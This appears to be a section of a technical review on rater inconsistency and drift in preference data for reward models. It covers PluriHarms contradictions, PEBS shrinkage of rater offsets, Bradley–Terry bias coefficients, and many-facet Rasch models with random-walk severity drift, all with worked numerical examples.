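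The clearest cases are 44 contradictions in which the same person rated an identical prompt and response from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated an accurate explanation of geocaching rules at 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference and 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot, though they acknowledge that these labels rest on their own reading of the content. Because they selected cases that differed by at least 15 points, these cases can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. They report only the size of the differences, so it isn't clear whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

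Two pairs of prompts in PluriHarms show the difference between random noise and a consistent shift in ratings. One pair asks for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the other asks how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. In each pair, between 22% and 24% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. The average scores for the app prompts were 48 and 49, so the individual differences canceled out. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction. Changes over time could be of either kind, and averaging more labels would remove only the random noise.

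### Inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing these findings to inattentive raters. If inattention were the cause, clearer tasks and the removal of careless raters would eliminate most of the variation. They report that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. They add that contradictions depend on the wording and type of content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain.

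The reactor prompts support their answer, because carelessness alone would be unlikely to lower the average score for one wording by 15 points. The greeting is weaker evidence, since a bored rater clicking anywhere on the scale could also have produced scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Passing attention checks doesn't guarantee steady accuracy either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes another CIFAR-10H participant who passed 8 of the 10 checks and was nearly perfect for most of the session, but declined in the second half before partly recovering. Inattention can therefore come and go within a session, which makes it a form of drift. The researchers picked this participant because their accuracy changed, so we can't infer from this case how common such changes are.

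### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A team with repeat data can drop raters whose consistency falls below a threshold, or keep everyone and weight each rater's part of the training loss by a consistency score. The team can set the threshold by collecting repeats on items with an obvious answer and measuring how much attentive raters vary.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can shift the average score as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. If a team dropped the less consistent half, more prompts in its dataset would be labeled harmful.

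This analysis measured inconsistency without repeated items, by dividing the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance in random sets of that person's scores. But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. A strict rater who gives 100 to every prompt in a theme looks perfectly consistent, while a rater who distinguishes mild from severe cases looks less so. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the measure itself.

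Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts. Their simulation repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with using everyone, 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half did. Some prompts near the dividing line would probably flip with any change of raters, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would help. They call it an open question whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

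The same choice arises for individual comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 59% of those marked "slightly better". Citing this difference, the researchers built their reward model from 291 strong preferences and left out the slight ones. However, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, since it is based on 46 strong and 29 slight choices. Leaving out slight preferences also gives the model little data on small differences in quality.

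Filtering does not protect against drift that all raters share, because no particular rater stands out as one to drop. If the rubric changes between repeats of an item, a strict filter may even remove the raters who followed the new instructions most carefully.

### Labeling studies that followed raters over time

Two studies outside preference modeling recorded when raters made their judgments. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random labeling.

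Agreement fell sharply as the time between the students' labels increased. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute, 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when it was longer. But the gaps also grew during the campaign, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, so later labels might have been worse for some other reason, such as fatigue or exams. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labeling on autopilot. Tweet length and labeling speed had no meaningful association with agreement.

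In this analysis, no student labeled the same tweet twice, so falling agreement can't show which students changed or in which direction. Three raters could also drift together and keep agreeing. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that future projects relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch, which would address both problems.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers, A1 and A2, labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing their sources. In each of two batches, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and A2 to 67.

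The changes had no clear direction. A1 switched three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 1. A2 switched two labels to "annoying" and none away, for a p-value of 0.5. A2's result could not have been significant, because the exact test needs at least six changes to reach the 5% level, even if they all go in the same direction.

Across A2's overall labels, however, the share of uses from 2026 papers marked as annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which A2 labeled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. Both batches were random samples from the same collections, so a change in the material probably doesn't explain the increase, although the evidence for a trend across the whole sequence is modest (p = 0.07). The hidden repeats couldn't have detected this increase because both showings of each item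 fell within one batch.

In a later set that also included AI-written papers, A2's rate for 2026 papers fell back to 5%, while A1's rose to 18% after staying just under 12% in both earlier batches. A1 had felt increasingly annoyed during the first two batches, but the labels from those batches show no such increase. Drift can evidently differ between raters, reverse between sessions and go unnoticed by the rater, so a team needs to repeat items across batches and can't rely on asking raters whether they have changed.

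### The missing measurement

Direct evidence of drift in reward-model data would come from the same raters judging the same responses weeks or months apart, with a record of which way their judgments moved. Such public measurements are hard to find. The preference studies above mostly show that judgments are unstable, and the two studies that followed raters over time concern sentiment and writing style. The closest work on reward models is the audit framework by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, which extends research on lasting differences between raters to changes within one rater but has no such data. Companies that repeat items for quality control may already have the necessary data and would only need to compare the signed changes across batches.

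## Estimating an offset for each rater and batch

Once repeated items show that some raters score higher than others, or that a whole batch has shifted, a team can estimate each shift and subtract it. A simple model for absolute scores is

score = a × r(x, y) + b_j + c_t + noise.

Here r is the reward model's output for a response, a is the slope that converts it to the raters' scale, b_j is the offset of rater j, and c_t is the offset of batch t. If a is 10 and r is 6, an average rater in a reference batch should give the response about 60. A rater with an offset of −5, working in a batch with an offset of +3, should give it 58.

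The offsets need a reference point, because adding 4 to every rater's offset and subtracting 4 from every batch's changes no prediction. The usual solution is to make the rater offsets sum to zero and set one batch's offset to zero. In *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018) make the rater offsets sum to zero when analyzing almost 80,000 scores that 221 raters gave to Slovenian exam essays over five years. They argue that it wouldn't make sense to call the consensus of all raters biased. But if every rater became 3 points stricter, the offsets would still have to sum to zero, and a model without batch offsets would give the essays lower quality estimates instead.

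Offsets also account for only part of the error in scores. Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimate that 10% of essays graded on a 50-point scale would get a score at least 5 points away from their actual quality. Most of this error comes from raters' inconsistency, which subtracting an offset can't remove.

### Pooled, separate and shrunken estimates

A pooled fit uses one slope and one offset for all raters. A separate fit estimates each rater's offset, called a fixed effect, from that rater's scores alone. Shrinkage is a compromise between the two that treats the offsets as random effects, meaning draws from a common distribution. *Who and What?* (2026), which analyzes how people label offensive language, describes a random offset as the baseline from which an annotator starts. It recommends including these offsets even for less subjective tasks.

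The shrunken estimate is the raw offset multiplied by a weight:

ω = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

In this formula, τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, σ² is the noise variance of a single score, and n is the rater's number of ratings. Suppose τ² = 100 and σ² = 400. For a rater with 6 ratings, the noise variance of the average is 400/6 ≈ 67, so the weight is 100/(100 + 67) ≈ 0.6. If this rater's scores average 15 points higher than the pooled fit predicts, the estimated offset is 0.6 × 15 = 9. With only 2 ratings, the weight would be one third and the estimated offset would be 5.

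The table gives the average squared error in the estimated offset under each method, assuming that both variances are known.

| Ratings per rater | Pooled | Separate | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 67 |
| 6 | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| 24 | 100 | 17 | 14 |

With 2 ratings, a separate fit is worse than ignoring the rater's identity. With 4, the two are equally good, and by 24 the separate fit is nearly as good as shrinkage.

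A team also has to estimate τ². If the raw offsets have a variance of 167 among raters who each gave six ratings, and noise accounts for 67 of that, the remaining 100 is the estimate of τ², the variance due to real differences between raters. The method also assumes that the reward model accounts for differences in the material. Otherwise a rater who received six poor answers by chance will look severe.

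### PEBS

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, applies shrinkage to the output of a reward model. "Empirical Bayes" means that the spread of the offsets is estimated from the data. The main test uses the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings. Raters moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number behind it, so different people could easily use different parts of the scale.

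The procedure has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons and then leave it unchanged. Raj fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which reached 64% pair accuracy on raters it had not seen.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the rater's scores from the reward model's outputs. This gives a raw slope and a raw offset. Raj did this for 1,394 raters with at least six scored responses each.
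3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary across raters by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the raw slopes, and replace a negative result with zero. Then shrink each slope toward the average, and do the same for the offsets.

In PRISM, the offsets have a variance of 116 and the noise has a variance of about 552 (a standard deviation of 23.5 points). These figures give a weight of about 0.56 for the offset of a rater with 6 ratings and 0.97 for one with 144, the most in the dataset. PEBS shrinks a rater's slope more when the rater's responses all have similar reward-model outputs, because the slope is then harder to estimate.

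Raj tested the method on held-out ratings. The root mean squared error (RMSE) was 25.52 points for the pooled fit, 23.73 for separate fits and 23.33 for PEBS. PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% relative to the pooled fit (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%). Separate fits alone reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own line. The remaining error of about 23 points includes a great deal of disagreement or noise that a straight line per rater cannot explain.

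Offsets mattered much more than slopes on PRISM. Shrinking only the offsets reduced error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Offsets helped even when Raj scrambled the reward model's outputs to make them uninformative, because they capture whether a person tends to score high or low. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the full method reduced error by 9.66%, but adjusting only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse.

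Leaving out whole conversations is a stricter test, because ratings from one conversation can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the rater. The gain on PRISM then falls to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a competing method that groups raters around learned prototypes, reaches 8.13% on the same test but needs extra computation for each prediction.

PEBS starts to beat the pooled fit at 5 ratings per rater, whereas separate fits need 20 to match the pooled fit. At around 3 ratings, PEBS is worse than the pooled fit, so Raj recommends using the pooled line until a rater has 5. If the variances in the formula were exact, shrinkage would help on average at any number of ratings. PEBS probably does worse at 3 because the estimated weights are unreliable when so few points determine a rater's line.

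A short pilot can indicate whether the method is worth using, because Raj derives a formula that predicts the gain from the variances and the number of ratings per rater. For PRISM, the formula predicts a gain of 8.43%, close to the 8.58% observed. But for MultiPref, where people graded their preference between two responses on a five-point ordinal scale, it predicts 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes bell-shaped variation on a continuous scale, and the steps between grades of preference may not be equal. Raj suggests that a model built for ordinal data might work better.

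PEBS also fails with some base models, the language models that developers adapt into reward models. Raj tested it on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each response is rated on five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated the five attributes as five raters. For reward models trained on coherence, calibration reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive.

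The two models with large losses produced coherence predictions in a narrow range. This may explain the failure, since a slope is hard to estimate when the predictions barely vary, but Raj treats the narrow range only as a warning sign. Training on verbosity instead restored a gain of about 42% on coherence for all three models, but verbosity predictions got worse. Because the "raters" here were attributes, the test is more informative about when calibration fails than about how people differ. A team could check the spread of its reward model's predictions before fitting offsets.

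### Why pair accuracy stays the same

PEBS can't improve pair accuracy when it adjusts the output of a fixed reward model. Suppose the model gives response A a score of 6 and response B a score of 4, and a rater has a slope of 5 and an offset of −10. The calibrated scores are 20 and 10, so A still wins. In general,

(a × r_A + b) − (a × r_B + b) = a × (r_A − r_B),

which has the same sign as r_A − r_B whenever the slope a is positive. A negative slope would reverse the order. After shrinkage, one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a slightly negative slope, but the measured pair accuracy was still 68.34% both with the pooled line and with PEBS.

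Calibration changes the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which affects the Bradley–Terry loss and the later training of the language model. The loss on held-out PRISM comparisons fell by 5.7%, though it barely changed for a typical pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because an offset added to both scores cancels out, so only the slope can change the gap.

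The equation above applies only to a fixed model, so relabeling and retraining can change pair accuracy. Suppose one rater gives response A a score of 70 and another gives response B a score of 65. If the first rater's estimated offset is +9 and the second's is −3, the corrected scores are 61 and 68. The training label changes from A to B, and a model trained on it can learn a different ranking.

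Raj relabeled PRISM's preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new language models on them with DPO. Pair accuracy on unseen raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for Llama-3-8B (one training run) and 12.9 points for Mistral-7B (average of seven runs). But if both responses in a pair received the same rater's correction, the correction could not have reversed their order. Some of the gain may therefore have come from replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's ranking. Training on labels from the uncorrected reward model would separate this effect from that of the correction.

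### Early and late ratings in PRISM

The tests above mixed early and late ratings, so an offset that changed over time could have gone unnoticed. Raj therefore sorted the responses by time, fitted the calibration on the first 80% and tested it on the last 20%. The gain was 7.55%, with an interval from 6.8% to 8.7%. This interval includes the original 8.58%, so the lower figure isn't clear evidence of drift.

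The test covers only a short time. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that they collected the data between November 22 and December 22, 2023, and that participants took 70 minutes on average to complete the survey and conversations. Most people's early and late ratings were therefore probably no more than about an hour apart. The result shows that a rater's offset remains useful later in roughly the same session, but it provides no evidence about whether the offset remains useful the following month.

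An estimated offset can also remain useful after the rater's true offset changes. If the true offset falls from 15 to 10 points and the team keeps subtracting 15, the remaining error is 5 points, compared with 10 without any correction. An improvement from the correction on later data therefore doesn't show that raters stayed the same.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. A language model tuned to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better with them than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. This might be because people's preferences had changed, or because the earlier ratings held little information about individuals. The participants rated new conversations rather than the 2023 responses, so their scores can't isolate a shift in offsets.

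### Batch offsets and centering

The quickest way to remove a batch offset is batch centering, which subtracts the batch's average from each score. Suppose the March average is 60 and the June average is 66. A March score of 65 becomes +5 and a June score of 70 becomes +4, so the order of the two responses reverses. The adjustment is right if the June raters were 6 points more lenient, but wrong if the new model's outputs were 6 points better. Telling these cases apart requires links between the batches.

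Centering is safer when items are assigned to raters at random. In *QoNext* (2025), more than 70 people each completed up to four sessions of 54 randomized question-and-answer pairs. The researchers subtracted each rater's average and divided by the rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in offset and spread. They used one average per rater for each rating dimension, so a shift between a rater's first and fourth sessions would remain in the data.

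Research on speech and image quality has dealt with batch offsets for longer. In *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models*, Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2021) point out that people tend to use the whole scale whatever they are judging, so a mediocre recording scores higher among bad ones than among good ones. They warn that normalizing the scores can make this worse when datasets differ in quality.

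An alternative to centering estimates an offset and slope for each dataset while the quality model is being trained. Training starts with ordinary squared error. Once the predictions correlate well enough with the scores, the procedure fits a line from predictions to scores in each dataset and refits it after every round. Each new round of training measures errors from the latest line. Unlike centering, this method includes in the offset only the part of a dataset's average that the quality model doesn't predict. If June scores are 6 points higher and the model predicts an increase of 4, the estimated offset is 2.

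In a test with artificial biases, the correlation between predictions and true quality was 0.77 with ordinary training and 0.93 with the correction, close to the 0.95 achieved on unbiased data. The gains were smaller on six real speech datasets, where the correlation rose by 0.01 to 0.05 on five and fell by 0.01 on the other.

The method relies on biases averaging out across datasets to make its predictions neutral, but rater drift in one direction would not average out. If outputs and raters change together, the model could also learn to treat features of June responses as signs of quality, leaving little of the drift for the offset to capture. Mittag and colleagues suggest fixing one dataset's offset at zero and its slope at one, which puts all predictions on that dataset's scale. A team could use its first batch to keep the original scale, or its latest batch to match current scoring.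 With positive slopes, the choice of batch changes the predicted scores but not the ranking of responses.

### Coefficients inside the comparison loss

Rater and batch offsets cancel when one person compares two responses in one sitting, but the effects of position and length remain. A team can add a term for each effect to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry loss. The position coefficient, κ, is the advantage of being shown first. The team fits κ and the length coefficient together with the reward model, then drops both terms when scoring responses. Each rater, batch, or rater within a batch can have its own coefficients. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) took this approach to crowdworkers' position bias in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* and obtained more accurate rankings than earlier methods.

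Sharing one coefficient across groups is sometimes better than giving each group its own. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) scores items on many features but uses one position coefficient for all of them, so that differences in position bias between features can't affect the scores.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb et al., 2025) uses a Bradley–Terry model with a slope and a constant for each of eight psychiatric experts. It converts the experts' scores for possible answers into comparisons, and the extra terms are meant to capture habits such as accepting fewer answers. But a constant in the log-odds favors whichever answer comes first in the formula, so it works like κ and can't measure how strict an expert is.

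Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) test length coefficients more directly in *BA-DPO*. They add one for each rater to the DPO loss and note that the same term works in reward-model training. The coefficient changes how much each comparison affects training. If two responses currently have equal scores, a comparison normally has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. For a rater with a length coefficient of 1, the weight falls to 0.27 when the rater chooses a response that counts as long over one that doesn't, because the coefficient already explains part of the choice. It rises to 0.73 when the rater chooses the shorter response.

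The method was tested on MultiPref, where PEBS had failed, using 30,847 judgments from 227 raters. A response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO made a small language model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the version with rater coefficients removed about half of that increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the whole increase wasn't necessarily the goal. The method doesn't correct for attributes that nobody declares, such as formatting.

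A single shared length coefficient removed about as much of the increase as a separate coefficient for each rater. Ferrara and colleagues explain that the trained language model gets no information about who made each judgment, so it can learn only the bias that raters have in common. The individual coefficients are still useful for identifying biased raters. In a test with artificial biases, they correlated with the true values at 0.95 or higher. But if a rater always chooses the longer response, that rater's estimate grows without limit, so shrinkage is useful here too.

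Ferrara and colleagues also prove that comparisons determine the differences between raters' coefficients but not their shared level, provided that the raters are linked by judging some of the same pairs and the responses in those pairs differ in the attribute. The same argument applies if each batch has a coefficient and anchor pairs link the batches. Suppose the data show that the length coefficient rose by 0.3 between March and June. Setting the March coefficient to zero leaves the March preference for length in the reward, while setting the June coefficient to zero leaves the June preference there instead. Unlike the choice of reference for a simple offset, this choice can change which response scores higher.

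Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the reward as a shared part plus a part specific to each data source. They adjust each source's weight during training to limit how much the model learns from the specific parts, without estimating coefficients for each source. The method could treat batches as sources, but it wouldn't estimate how far any batch had shifted.

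### Raters with unusual views

An offset can reflect a real opinion. A rater who gives every medical answer a low score may believe that chatbots shouldn't offer medical advice, and an offset model would treat those low scores as severity. Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between their experts are legitimate, since some experts accept more answers than others for professional reasons.

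The effect of shrinkage depends on how a team uses the estimate. Suppose a rater's real offset is −15 and, after 6 ratings, the shrunken estimate is −9. If the team uses the estimate to predict this rater's scores, the predictions will be 6 points too high. If it subtracts the estimate to put all raters on a common scale, 6 points of this rater's severity will stay in the data. Subtracting the full offset would remove that severity, but also any real objection behind the scores.

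Shrinkage also pulls raters with few ratings furthest toward the average. If people from underrepresented groups contribute fewer ratings, the estimates will reflect their views less. Raj reports that PEBS helped 71.9% of PRISM raters and hurt 28.1%, and recommends a separate check on minority raters where rare views matter.

Demographic information does little to identify these raters. Of six characteristics in PRISM, only gender had a statistically clear relationship to offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* similarly finds that raters' characteristics predict little of their inconsistency. A team therefore needs more ratings from these raters.

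Groups of raters with opposing biases can matter even if demographic labels don't reveal them. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters, 20 of whom leaned against an attribute that the other 40 favored. A single coefficient shared by all 60 predicted the votes of those 20 no better than chance. A separate coefficient for each rater predicted held-out votes as well as the true biases did, but the final language model was almost the same either way.

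## Tracking offsets that change over time

One offset for a whole campaign can't describe a rater who starts out lenient and becomes strict. Using one offset per batch doesn't work either when raters change in different directions. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because exam graders may score hundreds of essays over several days. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analyzed scores from a 2002 American high-school exam in English literature. As scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed, and others began to use the score categories differently.

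### The many-facet Rasch model

Much of this research uses the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. A facet is anything that affects a score, such as the essay, the task or the rater. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the model in a compact form, which in the notation used so far is

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = q − δ − s_j − τ_k.

Here P_k is the chance that rater j gives an essay the score k, q is the quality of the essay or the ability of its writer, δ is the difficulty of the task, s_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to k. Suppose quality minus difficulty is 1 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.3. A rater with a severity of 0.2 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance, of giving a 4 rather than a 3. If severity rises to 0.8, the chance falls to 48%.

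The offsets in the previous section subtract the same number of points from every score. In the Rasch model, severity lowers scores more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a rise of 0.6 in severity lowers the average score of a middling response from 3.0 to 2.5, but that of a very good response only from 4.8 to 4.6. Correcting every score by half a point would therefore overcorrect the best responses.

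### Three ways to add time

The simplest extension adds a time effect, m_t, shared by all raters, so that the severity of rater j in period t is s_j + m_t. With 50 raters and 10 weeks, this takes only about 60 parameters. But if half the raters become stricter by 0.5 and the other half more lenient by 0.5, the time effect is zero and the model captures neither change.

A second extension gives every rater a separate severity in every period, s_jt. This captures changes in any direction, but the same campaign needs 500 parameters, and the model estimates each one without using data from the rater's other weeks. If a rater scored only five responses in week six, the estimate for that week is very noisy, even if their severity was steady in weeks five and seven.

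The third extension links the periods with a random walk:

s_jt = s_j,t−1 + a random change with mean zero.

The variance of the random change is the drift variance. Suppose yesterday's estimate of a rater's severity was 0.2, with a variance of 0.04, and the drift variance is 0.09 per day. Before the rater starts work today, the best guess is still 0.2, but its variance has grown to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Today's scores on their own suggest a severity of 0.8, also with a variance of 0.13. The weight on today's scores is therefore

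0.13 / (0.13 + 0.13) = 0.5,

and the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, with a variance of 0.065.

This calculation is one step of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It works like shrinkage, except that it pulls a noisy estimate toward the rater's own recent estimates. Four times as many scores today would cut the variance of the raw estimate to about 0.03, raise the weight to 0.8 and give an estimate of 0.68. If we had assumed no drift, the weight would have been 0.24 and the estimate 0.34.

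Once a campaign is over, a team can also use scores from later days to improve earlier estimates, which statisticians call smoothing. If the next day's scores alone give an estimated severity of 0.9 with the same variance of 0.13, the earlier estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

A large drift variance makes the severity estimate follow the latest scores closely. This can help a team with a fixed standard, because whatever the model attributes to severity stays out of the quality estimates. It does harm if the scores changed because the outputs changed.

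### Simulated raters

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) treats each rater's severity as a random walk with its own standard deviation, σ_j. Severity stays almost constant when σ_j is near zero and can change more between periods as σ_j grows. Each rater also has their own score thresholds, since one person may avoid the top score and another may use it freely. The model estimates the severities, standard deviations and thresholds together, using scores from every period.

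Before seeing the data, the analyst has to choose a prior for σ_j, an assumption about how much raters drift. Uto's default prior has a median of about 0.14, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of 1. In one simulation, a prior that strongly favored small drift flattened real changes when each essay had only two or three raters. A loose prior made steady raters look unstable.

Uto ran 50 simulations for each of the 12 combinations of 100, 200 or 500 examinees, 5 or 10 raters, and 3 or 5 periods. About 60% of the raters had small drift, with a typical σ_j of 0.05, and the rest had a typical σ_j of 0.37. In one design, every rater scored every examinee. In two sparser designs, each examinee had three raters in one and two in the other, with enough overlap to link all the raters.

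The comparison model also gave each rater a separate severity in each period but treated the periods as independent. The table gives the average root mean squared error under each model.

| Raters per examinee | Severity, independent | Severity, random walk | Ability, independent | Ability, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
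| 2 | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

The random walk reduced the error in severity by 0.079, 0.089 and 0.124, or roughly 30% each time. The error in examinee ability, the stable signal here, fell by only 0.007, 0.013 and 0.017, or 2% to 3%. Most of the error in ability comes from having so few scores for each person, which better severity estimates can't fix. Adding a third rater reduced the error in ability from 0.552 to 0.467, five times as much as the random walk did with two raters.

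Tracking helped considerably in one situation that the average obscures. With 100 examinees, 10 raters, 5 periods and two raters per examinee, each rater gave only about four scores per period, and tracking reduced the error in ability from 0.625 to 0.570, or 9%. With 500 examinees, 5 raters and 3 periods, each rater gave about 67 scores per period, and the random walk did slightly worse on ability (0.548 against 0.541). With that many scores, a rater's offset in one period can be estimated without much information from neighboring periods.

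These simulations favor the random walk because Uto generated the data from the same model. Most teams would have to decide whether to model drift at all, but the simulations don't measure how much accuracy they would lose by giving each rater a single fixed severity, because both models compared let severity change.

### Real essays and raters told to drift

Uto also collected essays from 134 Japanese university students. Ten raters scored all of them on a five-point rubric over four days, a quarter of the essays each day, in a different random order for each rater. Because of the random order, different raters scored the same essay on different days, and no day had systematically better essays.

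Five more raters scored the essays under specific instructions. Rater 11 had to become stricter each day, Rater 12 more lenient, and Rater 13 had to alternate. Rater 14 had to use mainly the scores 2, 3 and 4, and Rater 15 mainly 1, 3 and 5.

The model recovered the three kinds of drift. Rater 11's estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32 over the four days, Rater 12's fell from 0.73 to −0.03, and Rater 13's went from −0.35 to 0.16, −0.68 and 0.17. Their drift standard deviations were 0.67, 0.33 and 0.72. Raters 14 and 15, who were not instructed to change over time, had drift standard deviations of only 0.09 and 0.12. Their thresholds showed the intended preference for certain scores.

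Most of the ten ordinary raters were fairly steady. Rater 9's severity, for example, stayed between −0.72 and −0.68. But Rater 6's severity fell from 0.44 to −0.02 over the first three days, and Rater 4's varied from day to day, with a drift standard deviation of 0.37. That was higher than the figure for Rater 12, who was drifting on purpose.

The random walk also improved the fit. Uto used WAIC, which approximates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better). For the ten ordinary raters, WAIC fell from 3,152 with independent periods to 3,134 with the random walk. Separate thresholds for each rater made a larger difference, since the random-walk model with shared thresholds scored 3,257. However, a second criterion, WBIC, was slightly better with shared thresholds for these raters.

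The study shows that the model can identify drifting raters when they score overlapping sets of essays in random order. It can't show whether the model recovered the essays' true quality better, because nobody knows that quality.

### Drift over longer periods

Four days is short compared with a labeling campaign. Over several months, raters might drift quickly at first, while they are learning the rubric, and more slowly after that. A random walk with constant drift variance wouldn't fit this pattern, but a team could set a higher variance while raters are new. In the worked example, raising the drift variance from 0.09 to 0.25 would increase the weight on today's scores from 0.5 to 0.69 and the estimate from 0.5 to 0.61. Slow drift can still add up over months, so the team should keep checking raters after their training period.

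Severity can also change without any clear trend. Hung and Wang (2012), in *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, modeled scores that five managers gave to 238 workers on four occasions. The managers' severity followed no predictable pattern, although one manager was always the strictest. Even that finding assumes that workers in the different departments were equally good, because a manager's low scores could also reflect weaker workers.

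Some kinds of drift are hard to detect even in simulated data. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) tested Rasch methods on several kinds. The methods were useful for finding raters who began to avoid or overuse extreme scores, especially when the change was moderate or large. They had more than a 50% chance of detecting a rater with practice or fatigue effects only when the effect was very large. A steady severity estimate is therefore weak evidence that raters aren't tired, which matters because fatigue is one of the most likely problems in a long labeling campaign.

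### Raters whose accuracy changes

Severity has no direct equivalent when raters choose a label such as "relevant" or "not relevant", but the chance that the label is correct can change over time. Many methods for choosing what to label don't account for this. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* that the traditional ones assume a single rater who knows every answer and never gets tired.

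*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) tracks each rater's accuracy with a particle filter. The filter keeps many candidate values for the accuracy, each with a weight, and updates the weights after every label. Suppose it has only two candidates, 0.9 and 0.6, with equal weights, so the expected accuracy is 0.75. The rater then gives a label that is almost certainly wrong. A wrong label has probability 0.1 under the first candidate and 0.4 under the second, so the weights become 0.2 and 0.8 and the expected accuracy drops to 0.66. Before the next label, the filter shifts each candidate slightly at random to allow for drift in the rater's accuracy.

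The method infers the true labels from the raters' own labels, so it doesn't need a set of known answers. It also uses its estimates of each rater's accuracy to decide whom to ask next. In tests by Donmez and colleagues, it predicted the true labels significantly better than a majority vote of all the raters.

Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, object that these tests were simulations and that real crowdworkers don't all follow the same random walk. They replace it with

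x_t = c + φ × x_t−1 + noise,

where x_t is the log-odds that the worker's next label is correct, and c and φ are estimated separately for each worker. A random walk is the special case with c = 0 and φ = 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, the worker tends to return to a usual level of c / (1 − φ). On judgments from 63 crowdworkers, who had rated how relevant web pages were to search queries, this model predicted whether the next label would be correct better than each worker's accuracy so far.

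The difference matters when raters take a break. If we apply the same equation to severity, with a usual level of 0 and φ = 0.5 per week, a rater whose severity is 0.5 today has an expected severity of about 0.03 after four weeks. The random walk would still predict 0.5. A team whose raters leave and return between batches could test which model better predicts the raters' first scores after the break.

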